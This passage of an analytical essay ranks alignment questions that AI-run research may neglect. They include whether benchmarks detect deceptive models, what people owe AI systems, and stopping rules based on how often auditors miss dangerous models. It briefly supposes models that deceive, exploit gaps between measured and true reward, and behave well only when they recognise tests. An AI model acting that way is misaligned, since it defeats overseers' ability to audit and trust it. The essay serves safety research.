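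But people throughout the field are asking the question. In its 2025 list of research directions, Anthropic called its own measurements of alignment "relatively surface-level" and asked for better ones. It accepted that they were enough for the chatbots of the time, but not for a future model that behaves well in the laboratory and could cause great harm. The underlying reason, according to Bowkis and colleagues, is that nobody can safely give a dangerous model the chance to do harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. Pachocki expects the main auditing methods to get worse as models become better at recognising tests.

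Anthropic describes the problem with two reward signals: *R*, the score that researchers can measure, and *R*\*, the true quality they care about. A capable model may learn where the two differ, such as which wrong answers score well. Anthropic suggests building test cases in which the researchers do know *R*\*. To check a benchmark for deception, for example, they could train ten honest models and ten that deceive people. If both groups averaged 85, the benchmark would not be detecting the deception, and agents shouldn't spend time raising scores on it.

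This question barely belongs on the list, because a developer, a government institute and outside researchers are all asking for better measures. It stays only because people may keep discussing benchmarks in general without assigning their research agents to test the particular ones those agents are improving.

### What people owe AI systems

If AI systems can be harmed, alignment research may harm them. Researchers deceive models to see how they react, train bad habits into them and run thousands of copies around the clock. A finding that models deserve protection could lead to restrictions on all of this, and on the products that developers sell. Customers might then get slower or more expensive services.

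No benchmark can measure what a model is owed. Asking the model doesn't settle the question either, because its developer controls the training that shapes what it says about itself. The refinery's neighbours could argue their own case, but an AI system's testimony is weak evidence in either direction, so people have to argue on its behalf. It is less clear than it seems which answer would benefit the developer, since a company might also profit if customers believed that its chatbot had feelings.

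Work on the question has begun, since Arb Research lists a model welfare team among Anthropic's safety teams. The team is not independent, because it sits inside a company that sells the models, but a developer is at least paying people to ask. The part that seems most likely to go unasked is whether a company should change how it uses its own research agents, because a yes would slow down the company's own research.

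### Threatening questions and questions that are hard to score

Some of these questions need to be studied by people who have nothing to lose from the answer. Outside funders could pay for a long study of chatbot users or for a different design of AI, and regulators could require developers to share their logs. A benchmark wouldn't help much, because a company with an excellent test for loneliness could still refuse to let anyone run it on real conversations.

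The questions of whether agents share the flaws they study and whether benchmarks measure alignment are mainly technical. Most developers would benefit from answering them, so the remedy is to build test cases with known answers, pay people to judge work that has no score, and set aside some computing time for both. Outsiders wouldn't need access to a company's secrets for an experiment that they could run on a small public model.

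A stopping rule for alignment research needs both remedies. Researchers have to do the difficult work of finding out how often auditors miss a dangerous model, and someone other than the developer has to be able to act on the result. The question of what people owe AI systems also threatens developers, but money and access alone won't settle it, because it depends on moral arguments as well as evidence.

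Developers may soon provide some of the access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. That could help a lot with questions about stopping. But the terms of publication will matter as much as the access, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's autumn assessment showed.

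### The candidates ranked

The ranking reflects how strong the evidence is that AI-run alignment research would neglect each question, not how much the question matters. Effects over years come first because outsiders are asking about them, developers hold the data, and little research on deployed products has been published. The last two are questions that at least one developer has acknowledged or employs people to study. The order in the middle is less certain, and one good experiment could change it.

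| Rank | Question | Evidence of neglect | What would remove it from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effects on people over years | Fairly strong: clear challengers, and developers control the logs | Independent researchers publish a study that follows users for several years, using developers' logs |
| 2 | A result that would end the alignment programme | Moderate: high cost and no score, but developers are discussing limits on capability | A developer publishes the result in advance and lets outsiders check for it |
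| 3 | A wholly different way of building AI | Moderate: heavy investment in one method, but a non-profit is working on an alternative | Developers or governments fund alternatives well enough for a fair comparison of safety |
| 4 | Agents that share the flaw they study | Weak to moderate: a plausible blind spot, with related work under way | Developers routinely compare agents with and without a flaw before relying on their research |
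| 5 | What people owe AI systems | Weak: one developer has a team, though its independence is doubtful | A developer changes how it uses research agents because of such work, or publishes its reasons for not doing so |
| 6 | Whether the benchmarks measure alignment | Weak: developers and outsiders already ask for better measures | Agents regularly test their own benchmarks on models with known flaws, and drop those that fail |
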